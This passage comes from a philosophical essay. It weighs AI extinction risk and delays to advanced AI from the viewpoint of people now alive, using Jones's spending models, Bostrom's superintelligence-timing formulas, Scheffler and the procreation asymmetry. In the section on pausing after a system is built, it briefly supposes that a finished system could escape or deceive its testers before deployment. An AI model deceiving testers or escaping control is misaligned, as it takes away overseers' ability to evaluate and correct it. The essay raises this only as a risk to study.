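Here u is the utility of what she consumes now, V is the utility of the rest of her life if she survives, and β reduces V slightly because it comes later. She should keep spending to improve her chances of survival until one more dollar would reduce her utility from consumption now by as much as it would raise her expected utility from surviving.

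The model also needs a relationship between spending and risk. Jones assumes that

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Unlimited spending lowers it to (1 − φ)δ₀, so φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the main case, the risk starts at 1%, and unlimited spending would lower it to 0.5%. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. Any catastrophe would come after ten years.

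With these assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. He also runs the model ten million times with randomly chosen values, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The average share is 8.1%, but in about a third of the runs the best amount to spend is zero. Counting one future generation as large as the present population, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average adult today, raises the main estimate from 15.8% to 29.5%.

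These percentages look too high, even by Jones's own value of a life. He puts annual consumption at about $56,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it would cost each person about $8,800 a year, or $88,000 over ten years. That would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life, less than half of what they would pay.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures income and spending over the ten-year period, but he values the rest of a person's life at 180 years of consumption, which should count as 18 periods, not 180. Correcting this divides the value of survival by ten, which has the same effect on the result as dividing the initial risk by ten. The table shows both versions, with Jones's other assumptions unchanged.

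| Risk if nobody spends anything | Share of GDP on Jones's equation | Share with all ten years' cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 3% | 27.4% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

In the corrected version, society should spend nothing if the risk is below about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Under this model, those estimates would still justify a very large budget, without counting any future people. If the risk is 1%, society should spend something only if a year's GDP would eliminate more than about 80% of the removable risk, rather than half.

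The sudden drop to zero also depends on the shape of the curve. Jones calibrates it by guessing what a full year's GDP would achieve, and the curve implies that the first $10 billion lowers a 1% risk by only about one in 800,000. That is roughly a fifteenth of the reduction that Shulman and Thornley's AI budget needs to achieve. But the first few billion dollars spent on a neglected problem may do far more good than such a curve implies, because people can start with the cheapest and most promising projects. Shulman and Thornley say that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, though they base this on an estimate for 2020. If good projects still lack funding, a modest budget is easy to justify to people now alive. Justifying several per cent of GDP requires either a risk of at least a few per cent or much better evidence that large sums would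 lower it.

### If some living people could live far longer

So far, this section has counted extinction as a loss of about 40 years of life for each person now alive. Bostrom (2003) starts with the same number in *Astronomical Waste*. He considers a utilitarian who cares about people now alive and people who will exist in the future, but not about creating more of them. Because policies change who is conceived, the people this utilitarian cares about are in practice almost all alive now. Bostrom says that if people live ordinary lifespans, extinction would be a very large disaster on this view, roughly on the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease. Such a utilitarian should regard preventing it as very important, but need not put it before everything else.

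Bostrom then questions the assumption about lifespans. Advanced technology might halt ageing within the lifetime of some people now alive, and they might live long enough to share in the resources of other stars. He thinks it would be unwise to give this a probability below about 1%, because technological forecasts have a poor record. These people might then live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. Even a 1% chance of that could be worth far more than 40 ordinary years of life.

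The measure that lowers extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about 330 million expected years of life. If each person it saves also has a 1% chance of living another 10,000 years, that adds 100 expected years per person and raises the total to about 1.15 billion. If the 1% chance is of living another million years, the total is more than 80 billion, and the years from normal lifespans hardly affect it.

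The 1% figure is speculative. A poor forecasting record is a good reason not to rule life extension out, but it is not a basis for assigning a particular probability. A 1% chance that *some* living people reach the stars also does not mean that each living person has a 1% chance. If only one person in a thousand would get the treatment, the expected benefit per person is a thousand times smaller.

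Bostrom leaves open whether the extra years would keep their value. He points out that Bill Gates does not seem much better off than many people with far less money, so vast resources might add little to a person's welfare. He replies that future technology may find new ways to turn resources into well-being, for example by extending life and mental capacity. But few of us would trade 40 more years of life for a 1% chance of 5,000 years, although the gamble offers more years in expectation. Those who would refuse either value later years less or object to risking so much on a small chance, and either attitude weakens the argument.

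Personal identity also poses a difficulty, particularly for person-affecting theorists. Suppose someone alive today changes gradually over a million years until almost nothing of her memories or character is left. If the being at the end is no longer *her*, its happiness does not benefit her, so on a person-affecting view it adds nothing to the reasons for keeping her alive now.

If the argument succeeds, it makes both speed and safety more important. A person who dies of old age before the treatment arrives loses as much as one who dies in a catastrophe, so Bostrom's utilitarian has to weigh the two risks against each other.

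### Vast numbers of other people who will exist either way

Life extension makes more welfare depend on whether people now alive survive. The stakes on a person-affecting view could also be much larger if far more people count than we assumed. The necessitarian curve fell to zero within two centuries because policies on Earth quickly change who is born on Earth, but they don't immediately change who is born elsewhere.

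Suppose there is a civilisation in a galaxy a billion light-years away. Our influence can't reach it faster than light, and until it arrives, the same individuals will be born there whether a legislature on Earth passes the licensing law or rejects it. Those alive when it arrives will therefore exist either way, so a necessitarian has to count them in full. After that, our influence will begin to change who is conceived there too. But if those already alive live for many thousands of years, our descendants will have time to help them. As our influence spreads at the speed of light, it will reach more and more stars, so the number of such individuals could eventually be enormous. Humanity's survival would then matter as a means of helping them, even though our own distant descendants would still have no weight.

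This argument applies to necessitarians, but presentists can ignore it because most of these distant individuals are not alive now. It is also highly speculative, since we do not know whether other civilisations exist, whether their members live long, whether our descendants could reach them in time, or whether contact would be good for them. If humanity's successors were more likely to conquer than to help, counting these individuals would be a reason against preserving humanity's influence.

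A stranger possibility is fission, in which one person divides into two. Philosophers often imagine a surgeon who transplants each half of someone's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with her memories and character. People might one day do something similar by scanning a brain and running many copies of the mind on computers. If every copy is a continuation of someone now alive, the copies may count as people who will exist either way. Living people could then give rise to trillions of minds whose welfare a necessitarian must consider, and extinction would prevent those minds from existing.

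Whether this works depends on what happens to a person who divides. Some philosophers think that fission ends the original person's life and that the two who wake up are new people. On this view, the copies are contingent people, and the necessitarian can ignore them as before. Others say that two people were present all along, sharing a body until they separated. But if there is only one person when no division takes place, the second exists only because of the division, and so she looks contingent too. The argument needs a view on which each copy continues the same person's life and adds to what she gains. Mind-copying must also be possible, and future societies must make many copies of people alive today, not just new minds.

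If we multiply numbers by probabilities, even a small chance that one of these arguments works could outweigh everything that happens to 8.2 billion people in ordinary lifetimes. A discounter can refuse to reason this way about tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. But then she is objecting to how these arguments handle probability, and her objection does not depend on the claim that contingent people do not count.

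### What people would lose besides years

Extinction could harm people now alive even if it did not shorten their lives. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, imagines that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after we die. He thinks most of us would be deeply dismayed to learn of the asteroid, and that many of the things we do would seem less worth doing.

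Scheffler gives the example of cancer research. A cure may take many decades to find, and most of its value lies in helping large numbers of people over a long period, so researchers would have much less reason to look for one if humanity were about to end. The same is true of a great deal of scientific work, political reform and building. Scheffler also doubts that people would be as keen to have children. Cancer researchers already keep working though they know they may die before anyone finds a cure, so the prospect of everyone else's death would discourage them more than the prospect of their own. He concludes that, in some respects, the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

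In the asteroid case, the people you love die early too, which could explain much of the dismay. Scheffler therefore turns to the scenario of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile but people now alive can live out a normal life. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, people in this scenario lose interest even in immediate pleasures such as food, sex, art and nature. The case is particularly useful for testing presentism because nobody's life is shortened, so a count of life-years shows no harm, yet the living seem to have lost a great deal.

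A novel is weak evidence of how people would behave. Scheffler acknowledges that his claims about our reactions are conjectures, and he speaks only for people who share the attitudes he describes. Two philosophers who commented on his lectures, Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf, doubt that so much would lose its value. Frankfurt thinks we could keep caring about whatever we value for its own sake. A person can enjoy playing the piano, for example, without expecting anyone to play it in the next century.

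On Scheffler's argument, the harm of extinction to people now alive depends partly on how it happens, because they despair only if they know it is coming. If advanced AI killed everyone in an afternoon, nobody would spend years in a world without a future, and this harm would be small. But the cancer researcher's project would fail even if she never learned of the danger. That failure can make her life go worse if welfare is the satisfaction of desires, because she wanted people to have a cure, but not if welfare is pleasure, because she never feels it. Scheffler seems right that we care about things other than our own experiences, but that alone does not show that we are worse off whenever something we care about goes badly after our death.

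Scheffler's views also bear on Bostrom's hope for enormously long lives. According to NYU Law's summary of *Death and the Afterlife*, which grew out of his lectures, Scheffler thinks personal immortality would undermine our confidence in our values just as humanity's imminent extinction would. A life of 10,000 years still ends, so this is not a direct objection to life extension. But someone who agrees with Scheffler should hesitate to assume that a life a million times longer is a million times better.

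If the argument about projects works, it gives living people a limited stake in whether there are later generations. A search for a cure may need another century or two of human life, and a religious or artistic tradition may need much longer, but neither needs trillions of people. In the licensing example, Scheffler's argument gives people now alive an additional reason to care about the 8% of cases in which the law prevents extinction. It gives them much less reason to care about the 80% of cases in which humanity survives either way, because later generations living at 60 could carry on most of our projects about as well as those living at 80.

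## What delaying advanced AI costs people now alive

Safety research that doesn't delay advanced AI costs people now alive only money. The licensing law costs them money too, but it also delays advanced AI by five years, and some of them will die in those years of diseases it might have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates how long a delay is worthwhile if we count only people who already exist. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at almost any mental task, a definition Bostrom deliberately leaves loose.

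He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die during the operation, but she will certainly die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously, so a world without superintelligence is not safe for them either. The patient might also do best to wait for a more skilful surgeon, as long as she does not die first.

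### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy when

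(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success gave people only 60 more years, compared with 40 without it, the threshold would be 33%. If life also got better, so that a year after success was worth two years now, the first threshold would rise to almost 99% and the second to 67%.

The 97% figure means only that launching today would be better for people's life expectancy than never launching. Launching in ten years might be far better than either.

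### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets safety research lower the risk while people wait. It uses five quantities:

- t is the number of years until launch.
- m₀ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work lowers that probability. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

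After t years, the risk is p₀e^(−rt), and the average person's expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

The first term is the life she can expect before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the years she would then have. E(t) is highest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

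If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise, the best time is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). While the risk is above that level, another year of safety work adds more to life expectancy than another year of ordinary deaths takes away.

Under the formula, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% of its level each year, waiting achieves so little that the optimal wait is zero. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait is 9.4 years. At 50% a year, it is only 3.9 years, because most of the risk is gone by then.

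### The licensing example

In the licensing example, the risk starts at 20%. If it falls by a tenth each year, it reaches 11.8% after the law's five-year delay. Bostrom's model then gives these results for the average person now alive:

| | No delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being alive at launch | 100% | 88.2% |
| Chance that the launch succeeds | 80% | 88.2% |
| Chance of both | 80% | 77.8% |
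| Expected years of life, if success gives 1,400 | 1,120 | 1,094 |
| Expected years of life, if success gives 60 | 48 | 51 |

The delay shortens the average person's expected life by about 26 years if 1,400 years are at stake, but lengthens it by about three if 60 are. In both cases, the law lowers her chance of reaching the new era by 2.2 percentage points and gives her an average of 4.7 years of ordinary life before anyone takes the risk. That gain is larger than 2.2% of 60 years, which is about 1.3 years, but smaller than 2.2% of 1,400 years, which is about 31.

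The law's expected benefits and harms to people now alive are equal if success gives them an average of about 216 more years. So whether the law is good for them depends, in this model, on how far superintelligence would extend their lives, which nobody knows. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because it assumes no reduction in accidents or other deaths unrelated to ageing and ignores the possibility of copying minds onto computers. But the figure also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in eight got it and the rest lived another 40 years, the average would be 210 years, just low enough for the delay to be worthwhile.

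The best delay is about eight months if success gives people 1,400 years of life, and nearly 11 years if it gives them 60. In the first case, the exact date matters little, because waiting eight months adds less than a year to an expected life of 1,120 years.

### How many people die while waiting

The model also assumes that people now alive die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year. That gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but puts far too many deaths in the near future. Most of these people are young or middle-aged and will die several decades from now. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, about 0.76% of 8.2 billion people.

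At that rate, slightly less than 4% of people now alive would die during a five-year delay, rather than the 12% in the model. Their chance of living to see a successful launch would *rise* from 80% to about 85%. Even if success gives everyone 1,400 years of life, the licensing law would raise life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,190.

The best delay also gets longer, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. If their annual death rate reaches 0.9% after a decade, the best delay for them is nine or ten years instead of eight months. This correction favours longer delays throughout the paper, because Bostrom's more elaborate models keep the same death rate unless he deliberately changes it. Waiting still has a downside, since about 300 million people would die during those five years.

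### Wealth without longer lives

Advanced AI might make people much richer without making them live much longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk such growth would justify. He supposes each year of using powerful AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. He says he made up the risk figure.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of about $40,000. Using AI for one more year is worthwhile as long as this multiple is less than the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is ten. As people get richer, they have less use for additional money and a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, so at some point they should stop using AI.

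When they should stop depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ:

| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare however rich they already are, so very large gains can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2 or more, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed, so people already near it would be risking a great deal for little gain. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the growth rate is only five times the risk, and society should not use the AI at all, whichever value of γ is right.

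Jones multiplies both the gains from growth and the losses from extinction by the size of the population, so population size cancels out of this calculation. Counting only people now alive therefore gives the same answer as also counting every later generation in full.

Counting longer lives among the benefits of advanced AI changes the result considerably. The loss being weighed is also loss of life, so the value of longer lives diminishes more slowly than that of additional wealth. Jones finds that longer lives can make large existential risks acceptable. Bostrom's conclusions about how fast to develop advanced AI depend on the same point.

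Jones's simple model covers when to stop, but it doesn't include a pause during which AI could become safer. Houlden (2024) added one in a post that extends *The AI Dilemma*. An error in the code initially hid some of the worthwhile pauses. In a corrected version from August 2025, a pause is best under some assumptions.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

The first of three complications Bostrom then adds to his model is that people may care less about later years of their lives. This is discounting within a person's own life, so the person-affecting objection to discounting by date does not apply. At a rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years count as about 33, and the 40 years people already expect count as about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the one people already expect, rather than 35 times as much, so they should be less willing to risk the years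 they have.

Second, life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer. This favours an earlier launch, and it can reverse the effect of impatience, since an impatient person dislikes waiting for a much better life. But with 3% discounting and safety improving by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 34%.

The third is caution. Few people would stake their lives on a coin flip that doubled their remaining years if it came up heads. Bostrom models this by raising the total amount of life, after discounting, to the power 0.74, a middle value from studies in health economics, so that each additional year adds less value than the one before.

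Applying his formulas to the licensing example, with his 2.5% death rate, gives these best delays:

| Assumptions | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years after success | 8 months |
| The same, with 3% discounting | 2 years 8 months |
| The same, with life twice as good after success | None |
| The same, with caution | About 1 year |

The allowance for caution is fairly weak. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of dying at once in return for a 60% chance of doubling her remaining life. Many people would surely refuse that too and would want a longer delay.

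### The old, the young and the worse off

The licensing law helps some people now alive and harms others, which an average over all of them hides. Suppose a woman of 80 has a one-in-three chance of dying within five years, and a healthy student of 20 has about a one-in-300 chance. The law lowers the woman's chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to 59%, but raises the student's from 80% to 88%.

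Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ, and says that those who are sick, poor or miserable have reason to prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and more to gain. Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick are badly off and cannot wait until a launch is safer.

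That depends on who counts as badly off. The woman has few years left, but she has already had 80, and the student will have had only 20 if the launch goes wrong. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens someone's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have the stronger claim. But these two would die at the same age without the drug, while a student who dies in a catastrophe at 20 gets a much shorter life than a woman who dies at 80. The example therefore does not show that a prioritarian should side with the woman.

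He also considers the view that about 70 years make a full life, and that later years add little. On this view, the woman would lose almost nothing from waiting or from a failed launch, while the student could lose 50 years, so the best launch date moves much later. Bostrom replies that old age seems to add little now because it so often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even today, many old people value their remaining time highly. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of their next year they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds would part with no more than a month.

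### Pausing once the technology exists

The analysis so far has assumed that a month of delay is equally useful whenever it comes. Bostrom thinks a pause does the most good after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence and before they deploy it widely. Until then, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on the stronger one. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a slowdown as researchers use up the easier ideas.

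With progress of this kind, the best pause is often between a few months and a few years. Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, people now alive would also do better if developers reached the most useful period for safety work sooner, because fewer people would die before it began. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The licensing law does nearly the opposite, because it delays the building of advanced AI. That five-year delay may improve safety less than five years of work on a finished system would. A legislature that accepted Bostrom's argument might instead let companies build such systems and require a licence to deploy them. This approach assumes that a finished system is safe to keep and study. If the system could escape or deceive its testers, or if someone could steal it, much of the danger would come before deployment, and a pause at that stage would be too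 late to prevent it.

Bostrom also models safety tests in which a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails 30% of the time. Such tests often expose a very dangerous system, but they can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. When tests are available, a rule for responding to the results is better than a launch date fixed in advance. Developers should launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests are useful only if the decision-maker is willing to act on a failure.

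### What the model leaves out

Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He counts only existing people and postpones the question of what would be best if future generations counted too. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds with moral status. He writes as though someone could choose the launch date, although nobody can.

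Attempts to pause AI may go wrong in practice. A pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to support a later one that would do more good. A national ban may move the work abroad or into secret military programmes. If computer chips keep improving during a pause, AI may advance suddenly and dangerously when the pause ends. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require so much surveillance that it leads to tyranny.

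A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom imagines that the people in charge are never very old or very sick, so each new group has its own reasons to delay the launch. The formula itself does not imply endless delay, because it sets a level of risk at which to launch, and safety work eventually lowers the risk to that level. But a presentist government may keep revising its plan in the way Broome objects to. Children born during the pause are less likely to die while waiting, so once the government counts them, it will want to wait somewhat longer than it first intended.

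The model also assumes that death is the worst outcome. A superintelligence, or a dictator who controlled one, might keep people alive in misery, and a person-affecting view counts that misery in full because the victims already exist. If about one catastrophe in five left people alive for 1,400 years, in lives as bad as the lives after success are good, the licensing law would break even despite the model's exaggerated death rate.

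### Killing 97% of people for the benefit of the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk figure to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Critics have used this against him with the example of a policy that is certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so the policy counts as an improvement under the first model. A launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone gets the same score.

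Nearly everyone finds the first policy monstrous. The launch seems, if anything, worse because it will probably leave nobody alive, while the policy leaves about 250 million people who can have children and rebuild.

Bostrom replies that his first model shows only whether a launch would raise life expectancy, not whether the risk is acceptable, and that his later models are more cautious. He adds that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the results are equally good. The lottery would also produce extreme inequality, which some people think is bad in itself.

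The inequality is a real difference, since everyone shares the same fate under the launch. The appeal to allowing technology to advance is less convincing, because a company that launches a system it expects to kill everyone is doing something to other people, most of whom have not agreed to it. The comparison also shows how much the model's answer depends on leaving out later generations. Anyone who cares even slightly whether humanity continues has a reason to consider the launch worse.

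### What people now alive care about

People care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and thinks its effects on when people would want AI launched roughly cancel out. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may prefer an earlier one for hers.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this covers only concern for people now alive, while many people, including him, also care about future generations. He expects that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey for this, but Scheffler's thought experiments also suggest that people want humanity to outlast them.

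Even a modest concern for humanity's survival makes a large difference to how long people could wait for advanced AI. In the licensing example, with Bostrom's death rate and 1,400 years at stake, they could wait almost 11 years instead of eight months if they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make that survival more likely. The risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. If Scheffler's argument about projects succeeds, a person-affecting theorist could count this concern.

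Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answers a similar objection by pointing out that a surgeon's patient makes the final decision, and an analysis of the risks can help her make it. In the same way, we can study what a launch would do to people without settling who should decide. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery fails at an important point, because a patient can refuse an operation and the student of 20 cannot refuse a launch that the woman of 80 wants.

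### Medicine without superintelligence

Bostrom's first model compares superintelligence with a world in which people never live much longer than they do now. If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, people would lose less by waiting. Suppose each person now alive has a 10% chance of getting the same 1,400 years from ordinary research. Life expectancy without superintelligence would then be 176 years, and the highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching would fall from 97% to 87%.

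Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer wait. In his example, ageing-related deaths fall by 90% within five years, and people could then wait 50 years for safer AI at about the same risk of dying as they would face in less than ten years now. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though he says it could change his conclusions considerably. Defending the paper, he has pointed out that progress against ageing has been slow and that few people choose to have their bodies frozen in the hope of being revived. He also thinks limited AI systems might speed up medical research, which is another reason to pause late if we pause at all.

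### The case for speed

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett goes further than Bostrom. He thinks we should usually do what benefits the billions of people who are alive now or will soon exist, and that delaying medical progress would gravely harm them. If a man stopped an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head and the patient died, we would say he had harmed the patient. Barnett thinks a government does much the same when it forcibly prevents companies from developing cures.

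He also rejects letting the number of possible future people decide the question. If there could be more than 10²³ of them and each counts in full, the interests of everyone now alive carry almost no weight by comparison, which he finds ghastly.

The surgeon in this example threatens nobody else. If her operation had a 20% chance of killing everyone in the city, the police could stop her without wronging the patient. Barnett acknowledges that his case for speed depends in large part on the risk being low. Bostrom's formula supports him if the risk is low enough. With the actual death rate of about 0.76% a year and safety improving by 10% a year, people now alive do best with no delay if the initial risk is below about 6%, and with several years of delay if it is 20%. So two people who count only the living can take opposite sides on the licensing law because they disagree about the risk.

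### The delays proposed in 2026

Häggström worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to press ahead at full speed. Amodei has since called for a slower pace and has in mind a delay of an "extra year or two". In the licensing example, such a delay barely changes the life expectancy of people now alive, even with Bostrom's death rate. A one-year delay raises it by about eight months, and a two-year delay lowers it by about two years out of 1,120. With the actual death rate, a one-year delay adds about 20 years and a two-year delay adds nearly 40. The extinction risk falls from 20% to 18% after one year and to about 16% after two.

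These figures assume that safety improves by a tenth each year and that the delay happens as planned. Bostrom regards a pause by the leading developer as relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts any developer's lead at a few months, so one company could hardly pause for two years alone. He suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

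The global ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want has no end date, though Bostrom thinks they would accept superintelligence after a very long delay. If the initial risk is 20% and success gives people 1,400 years of life, a 50-year ban would lower the expected life of people now alive from 1,120 years to about 430 in the model, and to less than 800 even if half of them were still alive when it ended. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, consider catastrophe almost certain. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by only 1% of its level each year, the formula gives an optimal delay of 31 years.

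## Why preventing miserable lives may count when creating happy ones does not

The arguments about delay left out everyone whose existence depends on the legislature's decision. Few philosophers who hold person-affecting views are content to leave out all of these people. Many accept the procreation asymmetry, which gives weight to those whose lives would be miserable.

McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, states the asymmetry as two claims:

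- If the bad in a person's life would outweigh the good, that is a moral reason not to cause her to exist, and indeed a reason to prevent her existence.
- If a person's life would be worth living, that alone is no moral reason to cause her to exist, though there is no general moral reason against it either.

*A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits Jan Narveson with first formulating this pair of claims, in 1967. McMahan named it "the Asymmetry" in 1981 and called it compelling but extraordinarily difficult to justify, a view he still held in 2009. McMahan's version concerns reasons for acting, while others apply the asymmetry to duties or to value. On the value version, adding miserable lives makes an outcome worse, but adding good lives makes it neither better nor worse.

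### Why ignoring all contingent people fails

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) imagines a button that creates a man called Zeke, who will suffer for 60 years and never be happy. Pressing it makes no difference to anyone else. Pressing it is clearly wrong, but as in Nikita's case, a necessitarian has to ignore the suffering, because Zeke will exist only if we press the button. A presentist has to ignore it too, because Zeke is not alive yet.

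Suppose another button would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. A defender of the asymmetry has to explain why Zeke's misery matters to the choice and Eve's happiness does not. The usual explanation is that Zeke would have a complaint if we created him, but nobody would exist to complain if we did not create Eve. Pummer says there can be no "ghostly" complaints from people who never live.

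In *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, McMahan raises a difficulty for explanations of this kind. If creating a miserable person is bad for that person, creating a well-off person seems to be good for that person, and it is hard to see why only one of these facts should give us a reason. Pummer accepts that his own account treats complaints and gratitude asymmetrically. Eve would be grateful if we created her, but on his account we act wrongly only if someone has a complaint. Many people think about wrongdoing this way, but his account will not persuade anyone who doubts that Zeke and Eve differ in the way the asymmetry requires.

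### Preventing misery as an aim of AI governance

Anyone who accepts the asymmetry has to give weight to laws that prevent miserable lives, however late those lives would begin. Suppose a government uses AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove, and for a thousand years a tenth of its people have lives not worth living. After two centuries, nobody it oppresses would have existed without it. A necessitarian therefore gives those later victims' misery no weight, while someone who accepts the asymmetry counts every victim's misery in full.

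Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, makes the same point with an example. Adam, who represents the current generation, can accept a slight loss so that three people with good lives exist instead of three others with slightly bad lives. Thomas expects all kinds of views to favour the sacrifice, because the three people with bad lives would have a complaint if Adam refused. He concludes that a great many views support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives.

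Many people under cruel governments still have lives worth living. On McMahan's wording of the asymmetry, their suffering is no reason to stop such a government from arising if they would not exist without it. Pummer's version covers more oppression, because he counts the suffering in a life even when the life is good overall.

Digital minds, if they can suffer, could greatly increase the number of miserable lives. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, reports the view that they could make the future extremely good or extremely bad, partly because they might have experiences that no animal can have. Our treatment of animals is also a bad sign for how we would treat minds that we regard mainly as tools. If a company creates a million digital workers whose lives are miserable, the asymmetry counts all million lives against creating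 them. But because happy lives would add nothing, a rule that guarantees these workers good lives and a rule that forbids creating them would be equally good as far as the workers are concerned.

### When only the misery counts

In a version of the licensing example with invented figures, each later generation contains 10 billion people. Without the law, 2% of them have miserable lives, and with it 1% do.

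| | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives | 80% | 88% |
| Miserable lives in each later generation, if humanity survives | 200 million | 100 million |
| Expected miserable lives in each later generation | 160 million | 88 million |

The law lowers the expected number of miserable lives by 72 million a generation, but only because it improves conditions. In the 8% of cases in which humanity survives because of the law, each later generation contains 100 million miserable people and 9.9 billion happy ones. If the misery counts and the happiness does not, each of these generations is purely a loss. On that view, a measure that lowered extinction risk by the same eight points but left the share of miserable lives at 1% would add 8 million expected miserable lives a generation, and the only benefit to weigh against them would be the survival of people now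 alive.

The benefit of saving the 8.2 billion people now alive would not outweigh the misery for long. If one miserable life counts for as much as one early death, 82 generations with 100 million miserable people each would cancel that benefit in about 2,500 years. Someone who counts this way ought to welcome extinction, because if humanity lasted for a billion years, as in Thornley's example, there would be a quadrillion miserable lives, or about 120,000 for each person now alive.

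The philosopher Nils Holtug raised this objection in 2004, as Mogensen (2021) recounts in *Do not go gentle*. Holtug imagines people who would be equally happy whether or not they had children, and argues that the asymmetry implies it would be better if they let humanity die out.

Human extinction might not end the misery. Mogensen points out that similar arguments overlook animals, which could outlive us. An AI system that killed everyone might then run vast numbers of suffering minds, in which case preventing the catastrophe would also prevent misery. This could support the case for AI safety in practice, but it doesn't answer Holtug, because the asymmetry would still seem to favour an extinction that left nothing that could suffer.

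### Cancelling suffering with happiness

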